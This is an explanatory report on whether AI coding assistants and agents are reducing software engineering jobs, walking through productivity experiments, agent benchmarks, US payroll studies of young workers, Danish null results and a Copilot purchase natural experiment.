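# AI and Software Engineering Jobs: The Evidence on Displacement and the Responses of Unions and Governments

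## How AI coding tools can change the demand for programmers

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code from a written request. Since 2022, technology companies have sold versions that write programs, and programmers adopted them quickly. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries, and 80% reported using generative AI regularly, mostly to write code.

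Displacement is a fall in the work available to people because machines now do it. How many programmers an employer wants depends on how well AI tools write code, how much of the job is writing code, what the employer does with the hours saved, and how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. Programmer hiring also fell after 2021 for reasons unrelated to AI, so job counts alone are weak evidence of displacement.

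### What programmers do besides writing code

Programmers spend only a small part of their week writing new code. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 developers at Microsoft in mid-2024 how they had spent their last five working days. About 12% of the time went to meetings and communication, 11% to new code, 9% to debugging, 6% to designing new systems and 5% to reviewing colleagues' code. The rest went to tests, documentation, security compliance, customer tickets and other chores. Only 8% of the people invited replied, during a company-wide security push, so the exact shares are uncertain.

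Other surveys find a similar share when they define coding narrowly. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two, by the research firm IDC and the software company Atlassian, that both found coding takes up 16% of working time. It also cites a study that counts debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) as coding and finds a share of over 60%.

The effect of AI coding tools on jobs depends greatly on how coding is defined. If coding takes up 16% of a 40-hour week, or 6.4 hours, a tool that halves coding time frees 3.2 hours, or 8% of the week. If coding takes up 60%, the same tool frees 12 hours, or 30% of the week.

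The share of work that involves code also varies by job title. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, scored job descriptions for the share of duties that consist of writing, testing, documenting, explaining or debugging code. The share was 47% for software engineers, 19% for infrastructure engineers and 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and products. In a large firm, colleagues also review finished code, automated tests and security scans run on it, and someone has to approve the release before it reaches users.

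### From coding assistants to coding agents

A coding assistant suggests code to a programmer, who accepts, edits or rejects it. The best known is GitHub Copilot, from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where many firms store and review their code. It became available to individual developers in 2022 and to large companies in January 2023. It completes lines or whole functions as the programmer types, and it has a chat window where the programmer can ask questions about the existing code.

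*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early controlled experiment in which developers built a small web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster, but the experiment tested a single self-contained task, without colleagues or old code. The gain was smaller in workplaces. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which access to Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. Less experienced developers gained most. However, *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a randomised study in which AI slowed experienced open-source maintainers by 19% on their own projects, although they believed it had sped them up. All of these experiments used tools from 2025 or earlier.

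A coding agent carries out a whole task and returns the result. On GitHub, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), a person assigns the agent an "issue", a written description of a bug or a wanted feature, much as they would assign it to a colleague. The agent then submits a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes for people to review and merge, so some of the work saved on writing code is replaced by reviewing work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests from five commercial agents and from human developers, 37,623 in total, made between December 2024 and July 2025. Quality varied by vendor. Developers reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by humans. Requests from Anthropic's Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours before a person first reviewed them.

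*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported the most recent measure, which comes from inside OpenAI. In October 2026, the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise is not a pure measure of ability.

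The tools are strongest at work with a checkable answer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates them by "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this figure rose from about five hours to about twelve between two Claude models released ten weeks apart, though with very wide error bars. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

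A model with an eight-hour time horizon cannot necessarily do a programmer's full day of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times used for comparison are for people new to the project, that the tasks come mostly from software and related fields, and that most jobs involve other people and goals that a program cannot score. When METR added tasks that require judgment in November 2026, its staff found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

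### Three channels from tool to payroll

Raymond and Dillon break a firm's need for any group of workers into three quantities. Let T be the total number of software tasks the firm takes on, m the share of them that goes to the group, and a the number of tasks each worker in the group completes. The firm then needs

L = m × T ÷ a

workers of that kind. AI can move each term:

- **Productivity (a).** Existing tasks need fewer hours, so the same workload needs fewer people. The term can also fall, if checking and repairing AI code takes longer than writing it would have.
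- **Scale (T).** Cheaper software makes more projects worth doing, which raises demand for every group.
- **Allocation (m).** Tasks move between people. A senior engineer who once passed routine coding to a junior may now give it to the tool.

Suppose a firm handles 1,000 tasks a month. Juniors do 40% of them at 10 tasks each, so the firm employs 40 juniors. Seniors do the other 60% at 15 tasks each, which also takes 40 people. AI then raises everyone's output by 25%, the firm takes on 10% more work, and the junior share of tasks drops to 30%. The firm now needs about 26 juniors and 41 seniors. Junior jobs fall by about a third and senior jobs rise slightly, even though both groups' productivity rose by the same percentage.

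The allocation channel also helps explain why demand could shift away from beginners even though experiments find that they gain most from the tools. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, suggest that AI may replace knowledge that people have written down, the core of formal education, and complement the unwritten knowledge that comes with experience.

Researchers can count workers but can rarely observe m, T or a, so they usually see only the combined effect of all three on employment. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm removes T, which both groups share, but not the other two. Hiring also reflects what managers expect from AI, so it can fall before AI produces any gain.

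### How far cheaper software offsets the saving

The scale channel depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. For example, a software market might have 1,000 programmers who each now produce 25% more, close to the 26% in Cui and colleagues' experiments. If programmers' pay is the only cost and wages don't change, each unit of software costs 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, of what it did, and competition leads firms to pass the whole 20% cut on to customers. With a constant elasticity e, purchases grow by a factor of 1.25 to the power e. The number of programmers needed is 1,000 times that factor, divided by 1.25 because each programmer produces more.

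| Elasticity of demand | Change in software bought | Programmers needed (from 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | 894 |
| 1 | +25% | 1,000 |
| 2 | +56% | 1,250 |

Higher productivity creates programming jobs if the elasticity of demand for software is above 1 and removes them if it is below 1. If customers bought no extra software, 800 programmers would be enough. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note in a footnote that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on this elasticity.

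The result depends heavily on the assumption about costs. If programmers' pay makes up only half the price of software, the same 25% gain lowers the price by 10% instead of 20%. At an elasticity of 2, employment then falls from 1,000 to 988 instead of rising to 1,250, and the break-even elasticity is about 2.1. A firm with few competitors may also keep the saving as profit instead of cutting prices. The cost of the tools reduces the saving too. At OpenAI, an extreme case, the median researcher's agent use in October 2026 was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, according to EconoTimes.

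The table also assumes that the 25% gain applies to the whole firm and happens only once, and neither assumption may hold. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites the 2024 DORA report, a large survey of developers, in which individuals expected to be more productive while their organisations delivered software more slowly and less reliably. The gain may also not be a one-off, because the tools keep changing. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

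This account also leaves out wages and the difference between one firm and the whole market. A firm that cuts its price also wins customers from rivals, so it can add programmers while the industry as a whole loses them. Many programmers, such as those at banks, build systems that their employers never sell. Demand for their work depends on how many more projects managers approve when each costs less.

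### Layoffs and jobs that nobody fills

A workforce can shrink because fewer people join or because more leave, and economists track hiring and separations separately. A firm can shrink substantially just by hiring less. The average firm in Raymond and Dillon's sample had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, or about 212 a year. If as many leave as join, such a firm could stop hiring and have about a quarter fewer technical workers within a year without dismissing anyone.

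So far the evidence points to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Raymond and Dillon find that firms hired fewer junior coders after adopting Copilot, with no rise in separations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that employment of young Americans in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Earlier automation produced both patterns: in the Netherlands, industrial automation pushed out existing workers, while in Germany, robots mainly affected young people looking for a first job.

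Dismissals and reduced hiring harm different people. A dismissed programmer can negotiate with their employer, may receive severance pay, and in some countries can go to court. A graduate who finds fewer vacancies has none of these options and cannot name the firm that would have hired them. People who keep their jobs may also lose bargaining power over pay, since there are fewer openings elsewhere. Reduced hiring is also harder to trace to AI, because a firm that freezes hiring to save money leaves the same jobs unfilled.

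### What an exposure score measures

Most studies lack data on which employers use AI, so they rank occupations by AI exposure. They usually start with O*NET, the US government's catalogue of each occupation's tasks. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) rated each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. In their "beta" score, a task counts fully if the model alone could achieve this and half if it would need extra software built around it. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks.

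The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Anthropic's Claude models to O*NET tasks and sorts them by whether the AI does the task for the worker or helps the worker do it. Asking Claude to fix a bug and pasting in the answer is automating use, while asking it to explain an error and fixing the bug oneself is what Brynjolfsson and colleagues call complementary use.

Neither score counts lost jobs. The beta rating is a judgment about what is technically possible, whether or not any employer has bought the tool. The Anthropic index records actual use, but only of Claude, and its March 2025 release covered only the consumer app. Neither measures elasticity, so employment can grow in an occupation with a high score. An occupation's average also hides large differences between jobs. Raymond and Dillon cite a test automation engineer who combines programming with physical tests of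 liquid-nitrogen heat exchangers. Exposed occupations also differ from others in education, remote work and sensitivity to interest rates, any of which can produce a gap between the two groups.

### What else hit software hiring after 2021

Technical hiring began to fall before companies could buy Copilot. In Raymond and Dillon's sample, monthly technical hiring rose from 2.5% to 3.0% of the technical workforce during 2021, then began to fall in March 2022, ten months before Copilot launched for large firms. Among firms that never adopted Copilot, the average monthly hiring rate dropped from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to wider economic conditions.

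Pandemic over-hiring is the simplest explanation for the fall in hiring. Technology firms recruited heavily in 2021 and then had more staff than they needed. If this is the cause, hiring should fall most at the firms that grew fastest, and recover once their headcount matches their needs again. The firms that later bought Copilot also had a steeper rise and fall in hiring, so a simple comparison with other firms can make that fall look like an effect of AI.

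The US Federal Reserve began **raising interest rates** at the same time, in March 2022. Software is an investment that pays back over years, so higher borrowing costs make fewer projects worthwhile. Higher rates should also hurt other rate-sensitive occupations, including those that AI barely affects, and the effect should ease after rates peak.

**The US tax treatment of research spending** is a less familiar possible cause of the hiring slump. Until the end of 2021, companies could deduct programmers' pay from taxable profit in the year they paid it. From 2022, the 2017 tax law made them spread the deduction over five years for domestic work and fifteen for work abroad. A start-up with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in programmers' salaries makes no profit, but under this rule it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year and owed tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000 at the 21%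 rate. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025. If the rule drove the slump, small firms short of cash should have suffered most, programmers of all ages should have been affected, and US hiring should have picked up from the second half of 2025.

Offshoring moves work to cheaper programmers abroad, especially in India, and the spread of remote work made this easier. It would show up as falling hiring at headquarters and rising hiring overseas. The tax rule discouraged offshoring because it penalised foreign work more heavily. AI could increase offshoring by helping distant teams learn unfamiliar code bases, or reduce it by taking over the well-specified coding that firms tend to send abroad.

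## US payroll records: fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The most widely cited evidence that AI is reducing work for young people comes from ADP, which runs payroll for employers of more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2025 and revised it in August 2026 with records through June 2026. They compare employment in occupations that AI could affect a lot with employment in those it could affect little. They call the gap an early warning and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

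### The payroll sample and the five exposure groups

The main sample contains only firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, because otherwise a new ADP client would look like a burst of hiring. It includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. A smaller sample, of firms present since January 2018, covers more of the years before ChatGPT.

Because the set of firms is fixed, the sample leaves out start-ups founded after January 2021 and firms that closed. Employment in the sample grew 6.3% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, compared with 3.1% for all US payrolls. The sample also overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, and has very few firms with under ten employees.

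ADP has job titles for about 70% of the workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill many of the gaps from the same person's earlier or later records. They conclude that filling the gaps does not drive their findings. The direction of the result is the same either way, but the size differs. Among 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, the measured fall in employment from November 2022 to June 2026 is 12% with the gaps filled and 8% without.

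They then rank more than 600 occupations by the "beta" exposure score and divide them into five groups. The least exposed group includes warehouse labourers, cleaners, plumbers and home health aides. Nurses, truck drivers and schoolteachers are in the middle. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants, customer service representatives, receptionists and chief executives. The groups have similar numbers of occupations but different numbers of workers. In November 2022, the most exposed group had 38.3% of the sample's employment and the least exposed had 6.4%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

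### Where the 19% comes from

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81).

Only part of that shortfall is an actual loss of jobs. Employment fell by 11%, and the rest of the 19% comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The 19% therefore depends on the assumption that, without AI, jobs for young accountants and programmers would have grown as fast as jobs for young nurses, cooks and warehouse workers. The age group can also shrink without dismissals if employers hire too few 22-year-olds to replace workers who turn 26, so the figure does not mean that employers dismissed a fifth of their young staff.

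Earlier versions of the study led with a regression estimate that allows for shocks to each firm. It was 13% on data to July 2025 and 16% on data to September 2025. Those figures are not directly comparable with the new 19%, which comes from a simpler measure. On that simpler measure, the shortfall widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

### No economy-wide job loss

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a steadily widening employment shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs, but no widespread displacement across the economy. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment rose about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups, it rose about 10%.

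Young workers make up less than 10% of the sample, too few to change total employment much. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. The 11% fall in their employment in those groups reduced the age group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations offset most of that loss, leaving the age group 1.9% smaller.

Employment in exposed occupations also fell among workers aged 31 to 34, by 1.7% in the year to April 2026, but grew by 2% among those aged 35 to 40, according to Stanford lab figures reported in Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026). The article, *‘It’s not going away’*, quotes Brynjolfsson's answer to critics who expected the gap to close: "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

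### Fewer hires and flat pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker first appears at a firm and a separation when a worker disappears from it. They add up each over twelve months and divide by the group's headcount a year earlier. Since 2022, both rates have fallen at all ages and in both the most and the least exposed occupations. Separations fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere, so the gap in young workers' employment came from hiring. If employers were replacing young staff with AI, separations should have risen in exposed occupations.

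A general hiring freeze could produce the same result even if AI had no effect. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, and a freeze would affect that age group most in those jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the divergence also appears in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where entry patterns in exposed and less exposed jobs are more alike. They also cite a study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed, college-educated workers in California.

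The sixth fact is that base pay has hardly changed. Real pay trends differ little by exposure, and starting pay for young new hires has no clear link to it. Base salary leaves out bonuses, overtime and shares, which are largest in well-paid exposed jobs, so total pay could have changed without the records showing it. Base pay may also have stayed flat because employers rarely cut salaries quickly, or because AI has opposite effects that cancel out. In economic theory, AI that takes over a job's simple tasks may raise pay because the remaining work needs more expertise, while AI that takes over the expert tasks can lower it.

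### Automating use and textbook knowledge

The declines depend on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic index described earlier to score occupations for automating, complementary and total use, and put all three scores into one regression. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about ten percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher in automating use. The gap was under four points at ages 26 to 30 and under one point after 40. Complementary use was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40, about 2.4 points at ages 41 to 49. Later releases of the index gave similar results.

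This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a rise in interest rates would not obviously affect occupations differently depending on how people use Claude. It is still a correlation, since tasks that people readily hand over to AI may also be tasks that firms were already sending offshore or handling with older software.

The researchers explain the age difference by distinguishing codified knowledge, such as the written rules of a programming language or of tax accounting, from tacit knowledge, which is unwritten, such as knowing which part of an old billing system breaks when someone changes it. Experienced engineers have this tacit knowledge, while graduates mostly have codified knowledge to offer employers.

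To test the idea, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, read the descriptions of 7,514 job titles and score each from 1 to 10 on codified and tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and older workers' employment grew faster in occupations with high tacit scores. The codified result is no longer statistically significant once they control for the share of graduates in each occupation, so they cannot separate the effect of textbook knowledge from that of a degree. The tacit result for older workers remains.

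### Software developers by age

The October 2026 edition of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's public dashboard, which is updated monthly, shows that employment of software developers since November 2022 has fallen substantially among those aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown in the older ones. The split by age is similar among customer service representatives. Among home health aides, whose work is barely exposed to AI, employment grew most for the youngest workers.

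The usually quoted fall of "nearly 20%" in the number of young developers comes from the first version of the study, which used 2025 data. In a newsletter, Sivan dates the fall from October 2022 to July 2025. The August 2026 appendix charts developer employment by age but gives no updated percentage. The old figure is easy to confuse with the new 19%, which covers all exposed occupations and measures a shortfall relative to other young workers.

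Pay for young developers rose somewhat faster than for older ones after ChatGPT's release, though the difference narrowed towards the end of the period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut back most on lower-paid beginners, which would raise the average pay of those who remained.

### Interest rates, remote work and the technology slump

The gap changes little when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for most of the rival explanations. They calculate how much employment of 22–25-year-olds changed in each occupation between November 2022 and June 2026, then compare the most exposed occupations with the least exposed. Without controls, the most exposed occupations did about 18 points worse. The table shows this estimate when they compare occupations that are alike in some other respect. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated here from the published standard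 errors.

| Control | Gap, most vs least exposed (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −25 to −9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| Interest rates, remote job adverts and degrees together | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

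Economists at Google had argued that rising interest rates caused the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. But their measure of sensitivity comes from interest rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods, so it may miss ways the 2022 rise hurt software and other office work.

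Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for the fall in the junior share of new hires that others attribute to AI, possibly because beginners are harder to train remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same regression on ADP data and got the opposite result, with the link to AI exposure becoming stronger and the link to remote work disappearing. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and define juniors by the seniority of the role, while the ADP study uses payrolls and defines them by age. These differences probably explain the disagreement.

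The end of the technology boom explains little of the gap outside computer occupations. In the sample of firms present since 2021, the gap is 19.3 points. It is 19.0 points without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms. This also counts against the change in research tax rules as the main cause, since that change mattered most to software companies. The tax rules and over-hiring may still have contributed to programmers' job losses, and these figures don't show what share of those losses AI explains.

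The decline also varied by region. Employment in the most exposed group of young workers fell about 21% in the western states and about 7% in the South. The decline was about 19% in the states where people use Claude most and smallest in the states where they use it least. AI displacement would produce this pattern, but the states with the most use may also have more of the technology firms that over-hired during the pandemic.

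### The education control

The share of graduates in an occupation is the only control that cuts the estimate sharply, to about half. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work lowers it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. In the larger sample of firms present since 2021, the graduate control alone cuts the gap from 19 points to 6.

If graduates had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as lost schooling during the pandemic or an oversupply of degrees, the lower estimate is better. But AI may affect graduates' jobs precisely because those jobs use what people learn at university. The control then removes part of the effect that the study is meant to measure, and the higher estimate is better. The data do not show which explanation is right, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

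They add that poor schooling cannot be the full explanation, because the pattern also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. In those occupations, employment of young people grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed. But in occupations where more than 70% have a degree, employment of young people fell overall and AI exposure made much less difference. A general slump in graduate hiring would explain that second result at least as well as AI does. The comparison is also limited by the small number of graduate jobs with low exposure, since no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates.

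### Trends from before ChatGPT

Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT. Office jobs did well in the pandemic while restaurants and shops closed. Among young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then began to lose ground, and have fallen about 30 points since the peak. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 are a decline from the 2018–2019 level.

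Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were only a return to normal, it would have stopped when the gap was back at its old level, around November 2022, but it continued for more than three years. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the whole pattern is an aftereffect of the pandemic. It does not show that AI caused the later decline, and Frank and colleagues found that AI-exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT appeared.

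The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause of the earliest losses. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February reply to critics, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared workers inside the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm equally. In this comparison, the decline became significant only in 2024. They accepted that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

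The within-firm results have since weakened. The August 2025 version put the relative fall for the most exposed young workers at 11.7 log points (a log point is roughly one percent). The same rules applied to the improved data give a fall of 5.3 points, which is not statistically significant. Looser rules about which firms to include give 6.8 points, which is significant. The second-most exposed group has a larger and steadier fall, of 11 to 13 points. This is strange if exposure drives the losses, because that group consists largely of managers, lawyers, financial analysts and designers, while software developers and customer service staff are in the most exposed group.

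These estimates are narrower than the 19% figure, since a firm that cut all of its hiring because of AI would show no effect in them. But they are the study's best check against coincidence, such as young programmers happening to work for firms that had a bad year, and they support a smaller effect than the headline figure. On whether AI is the cause, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*: "We cannot yet answer that question definitively."

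### National surveys and government records

The Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22–25-year-olds grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, a difference within the margin of error. The gap in the ADP data over the same period was 13.2 points. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, does not eliminate the difference between the two sources.

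Most of the disagreement between the survey and the ADP data comes from education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing 25 points faster than less exposed ones and the ADP data show them growing 7 points slower. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources nearly match, with gaps of 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. Part of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey to account for immigration. Without weights, the overall survey gap rises from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's.

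The national survey supports the payroll evidence for software and similar office work. The 19% figure does not represent young Americans in general well, because ADP's sample overrepresents young workers in finance and professional services and underrepresents those in schools and hospitals. Some of the missing jobs may also have moved to firms outside the sample.

Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, government records of hiring and employment. These records cover far more employers than ADP's but sort workers by industry instead of occupation, so a young programmer at a bank counts as a bank employee. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Tucker's raw figures as support because hiring of young people also fell in exposed industries in those records. Tucker also found that interest rates explain little of the divergence.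 The adjusted results are weaker support for their argument. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of the paper, early-career hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but some of that trend may have begun earlier. Such an immediate drop is hard to attribute to AI, since few employers had changed how they worked by early 2023.

### The Danish study and other null results

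The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links surveys of workers' AI chatbot use in late 2023 and 2024 to government records of earnings and hours. The surveys covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours between workers and workplaces that took up chatbots and those that did not. They found no significant effect in any occupation and ruled out effects larger than 1%. Workers saved about 3% of their time on average, but little of that gain showed up in their pay.

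*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the study's retitled version, reports that most employers in exposed occupations now run chatbot initiatives and that workers say they are more productive. Humlum and Vestergaard still find no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and they now rule out effects above 2%, a wider margin than before. They do find that employers added tasks such as checking AI output, and that some workers who adopted chatbots moved into better-paid occupations, though too few to raise average earnings. A revision of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* reports that the null result also holds for early-career jobs.

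Differences in timing and in the outcomes measured make the Danish and American results easier to reconcile. The Danish results run to about the end of 2024, and since then the ADP gap has widened and coding agents have improved a great deal. The Danish data on the earnings and hours of people with jobs are also little guide to what happened to graduates who never got one, although the workplace totals should reflect a fall in hiring.

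According to the Stanford lab's summary, Humlum and Vestergaard find the same pattern by age in Denmark as Brynjolfsson and colleagues find in the United States, but it is unrelated to whether a firm encourages its staff to use AI. If young workers lose ground equally at firms that encourage AI and firms that don't, the cause is more likely something common to both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that comparisons between firms also have problems, because firms choose whether to adopt AI, surveys measure adoption badly, and managers may cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do. Encouragement is also a poor way to separate firms when most Danish employers encourage chatbot use.

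Studies of total employment mostly find no effect from AI, as the ADP study did for workers of all ages. The Budget Lab at Yale, for example, found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total US employment. Economists using records of the whole Swedish population write in ProMarket that generative AI is not reducing employment in Sweden but is changing who gets hired.

### Developer totals and vacancies

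The total number of developers is a weak test of the finding, because growth among experienced developers can hide a fall among beginners. The total also began to decline too early for AI to be the only cause. The research arm of the payroll company ADP found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than in January 2018. Most of that period was before ChatGPT's release, and the best coding agents came later.

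Official surveys that cover developers by age are slow or noisy. The American Community Survey results in the ADP study stop at 2024. The monthly Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate, includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month. Its estimates for single occupations often change by 20% or more from one month to the next, which is as large as the decline being measured.

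Fewer job adverts may reflect a weak economy rather than AI. The Swedish researchers, who studied 4.6 million adverts, attribute the overall decline in Sweden mainly to monetary policy. Adverts can also overstate hiring. Wiles and Horton, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. Developer vacancies could therefore recover without a recovery in hiring, so payroll records would be the better guide to whether beginners are getting jobs.

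## GitHub Copilot and hiring at 5,414 firms

ADP's payroll records do not show which employers use AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to rely on each occupation's exposure to AI. Raymond and Dillon had GitHub's records of which firms bought Copilot and when. They matched these with employment histories that Revelio Labs builds from public professional profiles, mainly on LinkedIn. The sample covers 5,414 private firms based in the Americas and Europe, monthly from January 2021 to June 2025. The firms employ 45 million people worldwide, including about 38% of the US programming workforce.

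All 5,414 firms were already customers of GitHub Enterprise, the version of GitHub that large organisations use to store code and control who can change it. It is not an AI tool. The average firm had 8,284 employees and was 47 years old. By mid-2025, 62% of the firms had bought Copilot, and buyers generally gave it to most of their technical staff.

### Why buyers and non-buyers are hard to compare

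Firms that bought Copilot were already hiring more than other firms, so simply comparing the two groups' hiring would be misleading. Before the launch, future buyers hired 2.8% of their headcount each month, and the other firms 2.15%. Future buyers had also grown by 10.5% over the previous year, compared with 5.4% for the other firms, and were two and a half times as large.

The firms that bought Copilot hired most in the boom of 2021 and cut back most in 2022. After ChatGPT's release, their technical hiring fell about 10% relative to the other firms, because it had started from a higher level. But their technical headcount was about 7% higher than before, relative to the same firms, because the people they had hired in the boom were still there. The two figures could therefore support opposite conclusions about whether AI destroys or creates programming jobs.

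Counting from the month each firm bought Copilot gives no clearer result, because hiring looks 5% lower after the purchase but headcount looks 2% higher. The hiring figure is also unstable, since the same comparison showed almost no change in the version that Raymond and Dillon presented in July 2026.

### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

A natural experiment sorts similar firms into groups for reasons unrelated to the outcome, as a lottery would. Raymond and Dillon found one in the way large firms buy software. Before employees can use a new tool, legal, security and purchasing staff must vet the vendor and agree terms, and getting them together takes time. GitHub Enterprise customers already did this about once a year to review their existing contract, so adding Copilot at a review was much easier than starting a separate purchase.

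The firms had set their review dates before Copilot went on sale, and Raymond and Dillon used the dates on file in December 2022. Whether a firm's next review fell in February or November 2023 should have been unrelated to how many programmers it wanted.

The reviews increased Copilot purchases. In the months before a review, about 4% of the firms that still lacked Copilot bought it each month. That rate did not rise as the review approached, but it jumped in the month of the review. A year later, reviewed firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review.

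Firms with early reviews resembled firms with later ones in their hiring, separations, industry and mix of staff. The early-review firms were larger, though, because GitHub's salespeople, who earn commission on contract value, had originally signed the biggest customers early in the calendar year. Allowing for separate trends by firm size and industry changes the main hiring estimate by less than one percentage point.

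Raymond and Dillon measured the effect using difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes instead of levels. Suppose that technical hiring falls from 60 people a quarter to 46 at reviewed firms, and from 60 to 50 at firms still waiting. The economy affected both groups, so it explains a fall of 10. The review explains the other 4, which means hiring is 8% lower than it would have been. The method assumes that hiring in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the review. Nobody can observe that, but it did follow the same trend in the year before the reviews.

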